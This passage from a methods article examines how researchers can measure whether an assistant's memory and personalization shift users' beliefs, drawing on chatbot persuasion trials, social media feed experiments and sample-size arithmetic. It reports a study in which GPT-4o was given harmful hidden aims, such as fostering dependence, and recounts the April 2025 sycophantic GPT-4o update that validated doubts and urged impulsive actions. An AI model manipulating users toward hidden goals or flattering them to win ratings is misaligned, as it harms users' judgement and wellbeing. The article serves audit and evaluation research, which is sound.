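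Beliefs moved toward the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. When participants then chose whose answers to see next, about 70% followed the bot at least once, and those in the group with the bot also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs. These results suggest that one accurate source can improve a whole network. They don't show that tailoring helped, because the control group had no bot, and a generic bot with the same facts might have done just as well.

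The outcome a trial measures also matters. According to Akbulut and colleagues, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to readers' personality or ideology. People rated the matched messages significantly more persuasive than generic ones and were significantly more willing to pay or donate. But someone can call a message persuasive without changing their mind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their outcomes ranged from changes in attitude to ratings of how effective a message seemed. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

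Matz and colleagues also used short written messages. These can't adapt to the reader as a conversation does, so a profile might add more to them than to a conversation. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts also used short messages, and Shen and colleagues report that its gains were mixed.

Personalization can also backfire if the information about the person is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals matched to the recipient raised more money than generic appeals in only one of two studies. Appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An experiment that compares correct profiles with wrong ones could therefore find a large effect even if correct profiles are no better than none. The result also matters for assistants because their notes about users are sometimes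 wrong.

| Experiment | Exposure | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, relationship advice | Five days | Chatbot without stored information or instructions to personalize | None detected in closeness or reported disclosure |
| Month of daily conversations | Four weeks | Chatbot without memory or an instruction to use it | 3.0 points toward "friend" out of 100; none detected in wellbeing |
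| Political persuasion | About nine minutes | Same persuasion without tailoring | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Election network | One session of three rounds | No bot | 0.25 points on a five-point scale |

The effects of memory have not grown with longer exposure so far. In the DeepMind trial, closeness grew no faster with memory than without it. In the month-long trial, the small shift toward seeing the chatbot as a friend appeared within a week and then levelled off. But no trial in this section lasted more than a few weeks, and some people have used the same assistant for years.

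These experiments also don't test the route to influence that matters most for politics, in which personalization changes the slant of the answers. In the political experiments and the network experiment, the researchers decided which side the model would argue for, and personal information could change only how it argued. In the Princeton audit, memory seemed to shift the answers slightly toward the user's own party. A trial of that effect would have to let memory determine the slant, ask people what they believe some weeks later, and report the results for each party separately.

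### How to measure a changed belief

Shen and colleagues, at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, built a dataset called PUPPET to measure how people's beliefs change when they ask a chatbot for everyday advice. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again.

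The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Half the versions had the participant's profile. Within each half, one version had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, one had a benign hidden aim, and one had no hidden aim. When the aim was harmful, participants had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. The main analyses examine hidden aims and ways to predict belief change, so they don't settle how much the profiles added.

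Participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average. This PUPPET figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.4 points in the political experiments because it excludes direction, so one person who moves up 10 points and another who moves down 10 count as an average change of 10 instead of 0. The paper's other statistics imply that the average change with direction included was about 3 points.

The 15.7-point figure also includes chance variation, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, even if nothing has happened in between. The changes in PUPPET had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Changes that followed a bell curve with that spread would average about 18 points in size even if the increases and decreases cancelled out, so the 15.7 points alone are not evidence of influence. Researchers could measure the chance variation by having another group rate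 the statement twice without a conversation about it, much as auditors ask an assistant the same question twice.

Measuring how far each person's ratings move, whether up or down, can reveal opposite changes that cancel out in an ordinary average, as long as researchers compare randomly assigned groups. If ratings move by an average of 17 points among people with the assistant's memory on and 15 among people with it off, random variation in where people place the slider adds to both figures and can't explain the gap.

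PUPPET also shows that software that analyzes conversations can't easily replace such trials. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Almost none of the methods' scores were related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the highest correlation was only 0.14. Models that predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating did better. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Adding the person's demographics and personality made little consistent difference. This fits the small gains from tailoring, because a profile that hardly helps predict someone's reaction probably doesn't help much to steer it.

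### What a null result means for a billion users

A trial can miss a real effect, so a null result does not show that there is none. The DeepMind researchers planned for 380 people per group, which would give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but they ended up with about 330. For an outcome measured once, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.15 standard deviations either way. The trial would probably still have detected an effect of 0.30, but it had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, and about a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would lower these chances.

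Closeness differed by 0.02 points between the memory and control groups (95% confidence interval about −0.23 to +0.28). Repeated use raised closeness by 0.6 points over the five days, so the trial could have missed an effect of memory nearly half that size.

The paper divides each effect by the day-to-day variation in one person's ratings, which makes its effect sizes larger than if it had used the more usual variation between people. For closeness, one person's ratings vary by about 0.8 points from day to day, while the standard deviation between people is roughly 1.7 points. The upper limit of 0.28 points is therefore 0.35 in the paper's units but only about 0.16 in the more usual ones.

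To claim that memory has no important effect, researchers must first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The closeness result meets this standard with a threshold of 0.30 standard deviations, but not with one of 0.05.

The threshold should be low for a service with a billion users. If everyone's opinion on an evenly split question shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, about 40 million people would cross the midpoint. Even the 0.43-point shift from the political experiments would move about 7 million people across it, assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. These are not forecasts, because most people don't spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot and much of the effect fades within a month. But a trial with 330 people per group has little chance of detecting effects this small.

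Rare harms are even easier to miss. If memory seriously harmed one user in 1,000, for example by reinforcing a delusion, it would harm a million people in a service with a billion users. A group of 330 would still have about a 72% chance of including no one harmed in this way. Finding such cases takes a much larger trial or a different method, such as searching through reports of harm.

The DeepMind trial also tested only limited memory. By the last day, its chatbot had summaries of four conversations on set topics, and it was instructed not to speculate about the user beyond what they had shared. A commercial assistant may draw on years of conversations about work, health and politics, and may infer things the user hasn't shared.

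## What experiments on social media feeds taught

The longest trial of chatbot memory described above lasted four weeks, while experiments on social media feeds have lasted up to six months, on platforms people already used. The largest early experiments found no detectable effect of feed algorithms on political attitudes, but a later one found an effect. The likely reason for the difference affects whom an audit of an assistant should recruit.

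### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

A feed algorithm picks and orders posts by predicting what each user will click on, like or watch. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The experiment randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the platform's default algorithm for three months. The experiment was part of a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms.

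On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). People also spent much less time on both platforms. But the feed didn't significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

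Other experiments in the collaboration had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes. Hiding reshared posts did not significantly affect polarization, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads had no detectable effect.

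The researchers suggested that three months might be too short. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and could pass on posts the algorithm favoured to the chronological group.

#### The dispute over emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment by Guess and colleagues, to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. These changes altered the control group's feed, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election.

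Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been

(1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) = 0.78

of the chronological level, or still 22% lower. This is only a rough check. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the drop began almost halfway through the experiment. The changes probably made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was, but they may not explain the whole difference.

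Guess and colleagues responded in a letter to the journal. Their original paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the collaboration's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Courthouse News reported that Meta said it had been forthcoming.

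The critics did not re-estimate the effect on attitudes. The original estimate still holds for the feed Facebook ran in late 2020, but it may not hold for Facebook's normal feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had already used an algorithmic feed, so the researchers could test only what happens when people lose one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test what happens when people gain one, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of their participants were using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

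| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant, and no effect of switching it off was. That alone doesn't prove that the effects differ, because one result can just reach significance while a similar one just misses it. A better test is to add the two effects, which would sum to zero if switching off undid what switching on had done. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the effect of switching on was +0.12 standard deviations and the effect of switching off was +0.02. Their sum is nearly three standard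 errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change party identification or affective polarization. For people who switched it on, the estimated effect on the two outcomes combined was −0.004 standard deviations.

#### Why the effect outlasted the algorithm

A browser extension captured the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts were about 3% more common, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

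People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these accounts would keep appearing even if the user later turned the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in those of people who had not.

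People who had used the algorithm for years kept following accounts they had found through it. This could explain why switching it off had so little effect in the X experiment, and perhaps in Meta's too. But the researchers inferred this persistence by comparing two groups, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

Those groups also differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more often. Weighting the groups to match on such traits didn't change the result, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control.

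The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform and the period. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content engages people, which in this case happened to be more conservative. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

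#### Counting people who ignored their assignment

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers nevertheless included everyone who completed the final survey, and compared them by the feed they were supposed to use. This is called intention-to-treat:

intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the algorithm − average outcome of everyone assigned to the chronological feed

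Leaving out people who ignored their assignment would bring back the differences that randomization removes. Suppose the people most annoyed by conservative posts abandon the algorithmic feed. Those who stay would be more conservative on average than the chronological group, even if nobody had changed their mind.

However, people who ignore their assignment dilute the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose 90% of the algorithm group and 10% of the chronological group actually use the algorithm. The assignment then changes the feed of only 80% of people, so an intention-to-treat effect of 4 points implies an effect of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points on those people. This assumes that the assignment affects opinions only through the feed, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. Gauthier and colleagues made a similar adjustment, and it changed their estimates little.

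An intention-to-treat analysis can't include people whose final opinions are unknown. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 18% did not complete the last one. The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted their results and concluded that it did not explain them.

### Re-ranking posts without the company's help

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once, so Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a browser extension that intercepted participants' X feeds and reordered the posts before they appeared. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these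 posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

The 1,256 participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. About three quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

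Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding news from reliable sources. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, even when they added news.

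An effect this small is easy to overinterpret. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing a whole platform could have a larger effect. But the analysis excluded nearly half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, because they removed it within a week or completed no survey. This makes it less strict than an intention-to-treat analysis, which would compare everyone who installed it, though dropout did not differ between the groups.

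Researchers have more control on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 people. A feed designed to maximize engagement showed more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed, and led people to see their own network as more hostile to the other party. The engagement feed did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Auditors of an assistant could likewise ask users what they think other people believe, because these perceptions may change before users' behaviour does.

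### What YouTube recommends and what people choose

People may watch extreme videos on YouTube because the site recommended them or because they were already looking for them. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence for both. One team used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. Other research showed that viewers of extreme channels tend to be subscribers already.

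To separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used bots that first watched the videos in a real person's history. The researchers could then change what a bot watched next while keeping its past the same. When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

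An auditor could do the same with an assistant by giving several accounts the same history, continuing it differently in each, and checking how long the shared history affects the answers. The effect may last longer than on YouTube, since an assistant can keep a note until someone deletes it or the system revises it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's opinions, using a website that resembled YouTube. After each video about gun control or the minimum wage, participants chose from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, while the balanced version offered two from each side. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, including one on increasingly extreme videos, the recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30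 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects of long-term use. They also can't rule out effects on a small, vulnerable group.

### What carries over to assistants

If assistants work like X's algorithm, an audit that turns memory off for established users could miss most of memory's influence, because it would measure only what memory still adds. By then, the assistant may already have led someone to a new newspaper, a supplement or a firm opinion about a tax, and turning memory off would not undo any of these.

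New users are therefore the most informative group, provided the company randomly chooses which of them get memory from the first day. The trial would have to run for many months, because the assistant's memory of a new user starts empty. Studying existing users is less of a problem for audits that compare answers, such as Princeton's, because an assistant with memory off no longer reads its notes about the user.

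An audit should also ask about specific policies and events, because in an experiment on X, these opinions changed but party identity did not. To limit false positives, auditors should combine the questions into an index, as Gauthier and colleagues did, and choose the index in advance. They should still measure feelings toward the other party, which changed when researchers targeted hostile posts.

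Independence from the company is valuable, but it can limit the data researchers get. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but still concluded that Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Gauthier and colleagues needed no permission from X, but they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

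Independent researchers can't tell when a company changes its algorithm unless they record what people see. The extension that Stray and colleagues built logged 196 million items from participants' feeds, enough to reveal a sudden shift in the control group. Bagchi and colleagues had to rely on a dataset that Meta had not updated since 2022. For an assistant, the log would need to include each answer, the model version and the notes the assistant had read. Only the company has all of this, and such a log would contain far more private information than a list of posts.

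### Where the comparison fails

A feed selects from posts that already exist, so researchers can capture two feeds for the same user, label the posts and count how often each kind appears. Piccardi and colleagues could insert posts from one participant's feed into another's. An assistant has no shared stock of answers to select from, so auditors can't list what it left out and can only estimate the omissions from repeated answers.

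The X experiment also depended on public data. With the permission of 2,387 participants, the researchers looked up the accounts each participant followed, and these lists showed how the algorithm's influence could persist. Assistant users have no similar public list. If an assistant leads someone to a new source or habit, the evidence is in private chats, browsing records or the person's own memory.

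A trial that randomizes individual users should miss less of an assistant's influence than of a social media feed's, because an assistant answers each person privately. The exception is when people pass on what it told them. On social media, changing one person's feed can affect what their friends see, and an algorithm can change what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta experiment could not capture the effect on posting. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made an online debate less segregated, an effect visible only in the network as a whole.

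Of the baselines used in feed experiments, the chronological feed is the hardest to replace when auditing assistants. It follows a simple rule that anyone can check and that doesn't involve predicting anything about the user. It isn't neutral, since it showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content, and on X it reflected whom the algorithm had led people to follow. An assistant with memory off can serve as a baseline, but it is still a model that the company trained and instructed, and can change at any time. Auditors who use it should save its answers throughout the trial to tell whether a difference came from memory or from a change in the baseline.

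## Experiments inside a running assistant

Most of the trials described so far used a chatbot that researchers had set up, with fixed topics and a few hours of conversation. An experiment inside ChatGPT or Gemini can run for months and cover whatever people already use the product for. Only the company can withhold or delay the memory feature for some accounts. Outside researchers can encourage users to change their own settings, or study a launch that reaches some countries before others.

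### Withholding memory or delaying it

A holdout group is a random set of users who never get a feature. The company might leave memory off for a random 1% of new accounts and compare those users' opinions and habits a year later with everyone else's. It should start with new accounts because, as the X experiment suggested, switching personalization off may not undo the effects it has already had.

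Without a holdout, a company can only compare users before and after the launch. *MMAG* (2025) reports that after the Heero application introduced memory, user retention rose by 20% over four weeks and conversations became 30% longer. A new model or an advertising campaign in the same weeks could have caused part of these increases, and a holdout group would have shown whether it did.

A holdout fails if its members get memory some other way. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, people can stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts, each with its own memory, so someone in the holdout could open a second account with memory turned on. Others might switch to a competitor. In the DeepMind trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for how often participants said they used AI, to check whether other chatbots had affected the results. After this adjustment,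 no effect of personalization gained or lost significance at the 5% level. But they used each participant's earliest answer, so the adjustment couldn't correct for people who turned to another assistant because theirs had no memory.

Turning off memory for a holdout group can also remove features that depend on it. ChatGPT's Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI launched in 2025 and has since retired, worked only with memory on, so a trial at that time would have measured the combined effect of both features.

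With random timing, every account eventually gets memory, but the length of the wait is random. Some new accounts might get it at once, others after three months and others after six. At the three-month mark, the company compares accounts that have had memory from the start with accounts of the same age that are still waiting. Once the last group gets memory, there is no one left to compare with who has never had it, so this design can't measure effects that take longer than the longest wait to appear.

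An experiment can also randomize each conversation separately. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) built an AI diary companion that 40 people used for four months, and randomly assigned each of the 1,872 sessions to one of seven memory systems. On standard tests of recall, accuracy ranged from 19.7% with the simplest system to 70.1% with the most extensive, but users' satisfaction hardly differed. Every system included a summary of earlier conversations, so the study measured only the value of memory beyond that summary. Switching systems between sessions suits outcomes such as satisfaction with a session, but not beliefs, which carry over from one session to the next.

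### Encouraging people to change the setting

Researchers who can't control the product can ask or pay a random half of their participants to turn memory on, or to turn it off. They then compare the two halves and, as in the X experiment, divide the difference in outcomes by the share of people who changed their setting because of the request.

Dividing the effect of an offer by the share of people who took it up can greatly change the result. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. The offer lowered the share of visits that led to a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. If the whole reduction came from patients who used the chatbot, the effect on them was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27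 points.

This larger figure applies only to people whom the offer persuaded. In the hospital, younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, and other patients might have reacted differently. An encouragement design also fails if the encouragement itself changes opinions. A message warning that memory builds a profile of the user could make people distrust the assistant even if they never change the setting. A neutral message helps, and so does sending the other group a similar message about an unrelated setting.

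### Launches that reach countries at different times

Companies often launch a feature in some countries first. Nobody assigns the delay at random, but researchers can compare how outcomes change in the two sets of countries, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change where the feature has launched − change where it has not

The method assumes that both sets of countries would have followed parallel trends without the feature.

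In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared petitions on Change.org across four countries. The site's AI writing tool was fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it reached Australia. The researchers checked that petitions in these countries had followed similar trends before the tool was introduced. They excluded the 26 weeks in which the site was testing the tool, because they couldn't tell who had access. The tool lengthened the typical petition by 54 words and made petitions more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The researchers had collected 1.5 million petitions, so the uncertainty probably came mostly from having only four countries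 to compare.

The withdrawal of a feature can serve the same purpose. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, with developers in France and Portugal.

ChatGPT's memory also reached Europe late. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats, but The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* reports that the launch excluded the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. The feature launched in America on April 10 and, according to OpenAI, in Europe on May 8. It was off by default in Europe, while paying users elsewhere got it automatically if they had memory on. Free users everywhere began getting it on June 3, and Europeans again had to opt in.

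No study using this delay seems to have been published, and one would have been difficult. Four weeks is a short time for beliefs to change. The comparison would have tested only an upgrade to memory, because ChatGPT could already save individual notes. Political opinion in the United States and Europe can also diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. In the middle of the four weeks, OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. Comparing the regions would have cancelled out any effect the update had on users in both, but not any extra effect on users with the new memory.

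The 2026 memory redesign offered another chance, since OpenAI released it to paying American users first and to users in other countries over the following weeks. Researchers can use such a launch only if they have already surveyed people in several countries, usually without knowing the launch date.

### Measuring outcomes outside the chat

The conversations a company already has are a poor measure of how memory affects its users, because memory changes what people need to type. Someone whose assistant remembers their job no longer has to mention it, so their messages will look different even if they think and behave as before. People who stop using the assistant send no more messages to study. Messages also don't always reveal what people believe. For example, a question about a vaccine doesn't show whether the person asking trusts the vaccine.

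The hospital experiment shows what each kind of data can add. In the chat logs, the chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Hospital records showed that prescriptions fell and the share of visits with a test rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. In surveys, patients who had been offered the chatbot said they were less satisfied with the consultation and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though some of these estimates were imprecise.

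Better text doesn't guarantee a better outcome. On Change.org, independent raters judged petitions written with access to an AI tool to be better written and more persuasive, but those petitions didn't attract more comments or signatures than petitions written without access to it.

An audit of beliefs needs surveys, and an audit of habits needs records such as news subscriptions or browsing data that participants agree to share. The survey should go to users with and without memory at the same time and shouldn't mention memory. Researchers should also compare the two groups' response rates, because users with memory may be more willing to answer the company's questions if memory makes them fonder of the assistant.

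### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that a real effect of the chosen size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of possible results to exceed that threshold.

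An audit also has to detect whether memory affects two kinds of user differently. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each make up half of the sample. Each party's estimated effect has twice the variance of the overall average because it uses half as many people. The difference between the two estimates has the sum of their variances, which is four times the variance of the overall average. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

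| Size in standard deviations | People per group to detect an average effect | People per group to detect an equally large difference between two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 698 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 157,000 |

Opposite effects are easier to detect than the table may suggest. If memory moves Democrats 0.1 to the left and Republicans 0.1 to the right, the effects differ by 0.2, and 1,570 people per group are enough to detect that difference.

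Asking the same question before the trial also helps. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance and cuts the number of people needed per group from 1,570 to 565. Low take-up raises the number needed. If encouragement changes the setting for only half of those who receive it, the measured effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. At the hospital's rate of 17%, it would need about 35 times as many, or 54,000 per group for an effect of 0.1.

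Gauthier and colleagues kept nearly 5,000 people in their X experiment until the end. With a sample that size and nearly full compliance, outside researchers could detect an average effect of about 0.08, or a difference of about 0.16 between the effects in two halves of the sample. They are unlikely to detect an effect of 0.02, because that would require more than 78,000 people to answer surveys months apart.

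A company could manage that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. A 1% holdout would have contained 5 million people, and if 1% of them had answered a survey, the company would have had 50,000 responses. To detect a difference of 0.02 between the parties, it would have needed about 3% of the holdout to answer. Outsiders can't detect effects this small without the company's cooperation, even though such effects could matter across a billion users.

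### When users influence one another

People in the holdout group, whose assistant has no memory, can still feel the effects of memory because they talk to people who have it and read emails, posts and petitions that others wrote with an assistant. If this moves the holdout group 30% as far as the memory group, the measured difference will be only 70% of the true effect. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If memory helped some people write better petitions, those petitions might draw signatures away from everyone else's, and the gap between the two groups would be larger than the memory group's gain.

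Chen and colleagues tested for spillover by randomizing twice. They first assigned doctors to an exposed or an unexposed group, then offered the chatbot to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients. Patients without the chatbot received similar treatment from doctors in both groups, so the exposed doctors don't seem to have changed how they treated patients in general. But only about one in 12 of the exposed doctors' patients had used the chatbot, and the result could be different if most did.

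Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole groups of people who influence one another. Households suit decisions that couples discuss, schools suit students, and regions suit local news and local politics. The cost is a larger sample, because people in the same group tend to be alike and each additional person adds less information:

people needed = usual number × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, *m* is the number of people surveyed in each household, school or region, and ρ is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between these groups rather than within them. With two people per household and ρ = 0.5, a trial needs 1.5 times the usual number of people. With 500 students per school and ρ = 0.02, it needs 11 times as many, which raises the sample on each side from 1,570 people to about 17,000, or 35 schools.

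When a trial randomizes by region, the number of regions limits how small an effect it can detect. If ρ is 0.01, a trial needs at least 16 regions in each group to detect an effect of 0.1, however many people it surveys, and 392 to detect an effect of 0.02. Randomizing by region can therefore reveal large community-wide effects but not tiny ones. Text that people post online elsewhere can also still reach any region.

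Schools and employers could run such a trial themselves. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the owner of an enterprise account can turn memory off for the whole organization. A group of companies could therefore choose at random which of them turn it off.

### When the model changes during the experiment

A trial of free ChatGPT accounts that ran from May to October 2026 would have covered two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, the start of the new memory system's launch, a switch to GPT-5.6 Luna and another to GPT-6. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison if every group gets each update at the same time, but the measured effect is an average over several versions and may not match the effect in any one of them.

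Researchers can deal with model changes during a trial by adding new users each month and recording which model wrote each answer. They can then compare the effect of, say, two months of memory under different models. They should also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every week, because a company may change a model without changing its name. Freezing the model for everyone in the trial would work less well, because participants would be using a product that other people no longer had. The company would also have to make special arrangements to keep the model running, since OpenAI generally keeps an old model in ChatGPT for only 90 days after releasing its successor.

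Model updates harm a trial more when they reach its groups at different times. If a company gives a new model to users with memory first, or to one country before another, the trial can't separate the model's effect from the effect of memory.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also run a properly randomized test but measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time.

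The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

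The model generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations and A/B tests. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday.

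A larger A/B test would have made the mistake worse by providing stronger evidence that users liked the model. Asking users about a plan or a grievance before and after they discussed it with ChatGPT might have caught the problem, by showing whether the new model left them more certain than the old one did.

OpenAI described no experiment that could show whether memory made sycophancy worse in general, rather than only in the cases it had seen. Such an experiment would take four groups, with each model tested with memory on and off:

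extra effect of memory = (new model, on − new model, off) − (old model, on − old model, off)

An interaction between two changes is a difference between two effects, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Testing each change separately can't reveal it. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the problem.

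OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying new models early. These volunteers may notice problems that tests miss, but they can't replace a random sample.

### Consent, withheld benefits and engagement

Companies routinely test features without asking each user. OpenAI first gave memory to a small portion of ChatGPT users in February 2024 to learn how useful it was. Measuring users' political beliefs is more intrusive than testing a feature's usefulness. A defender of such experiments can reply that the company would otherwise give memory to everyone and measure nothing. That is a good argument for withholding or delaying memory for some users, since everyone still gets a version of the product that the company considers acceptable. It doesn't justify making answers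 more slanted to measure the effect. That would require participants' explicit consent.

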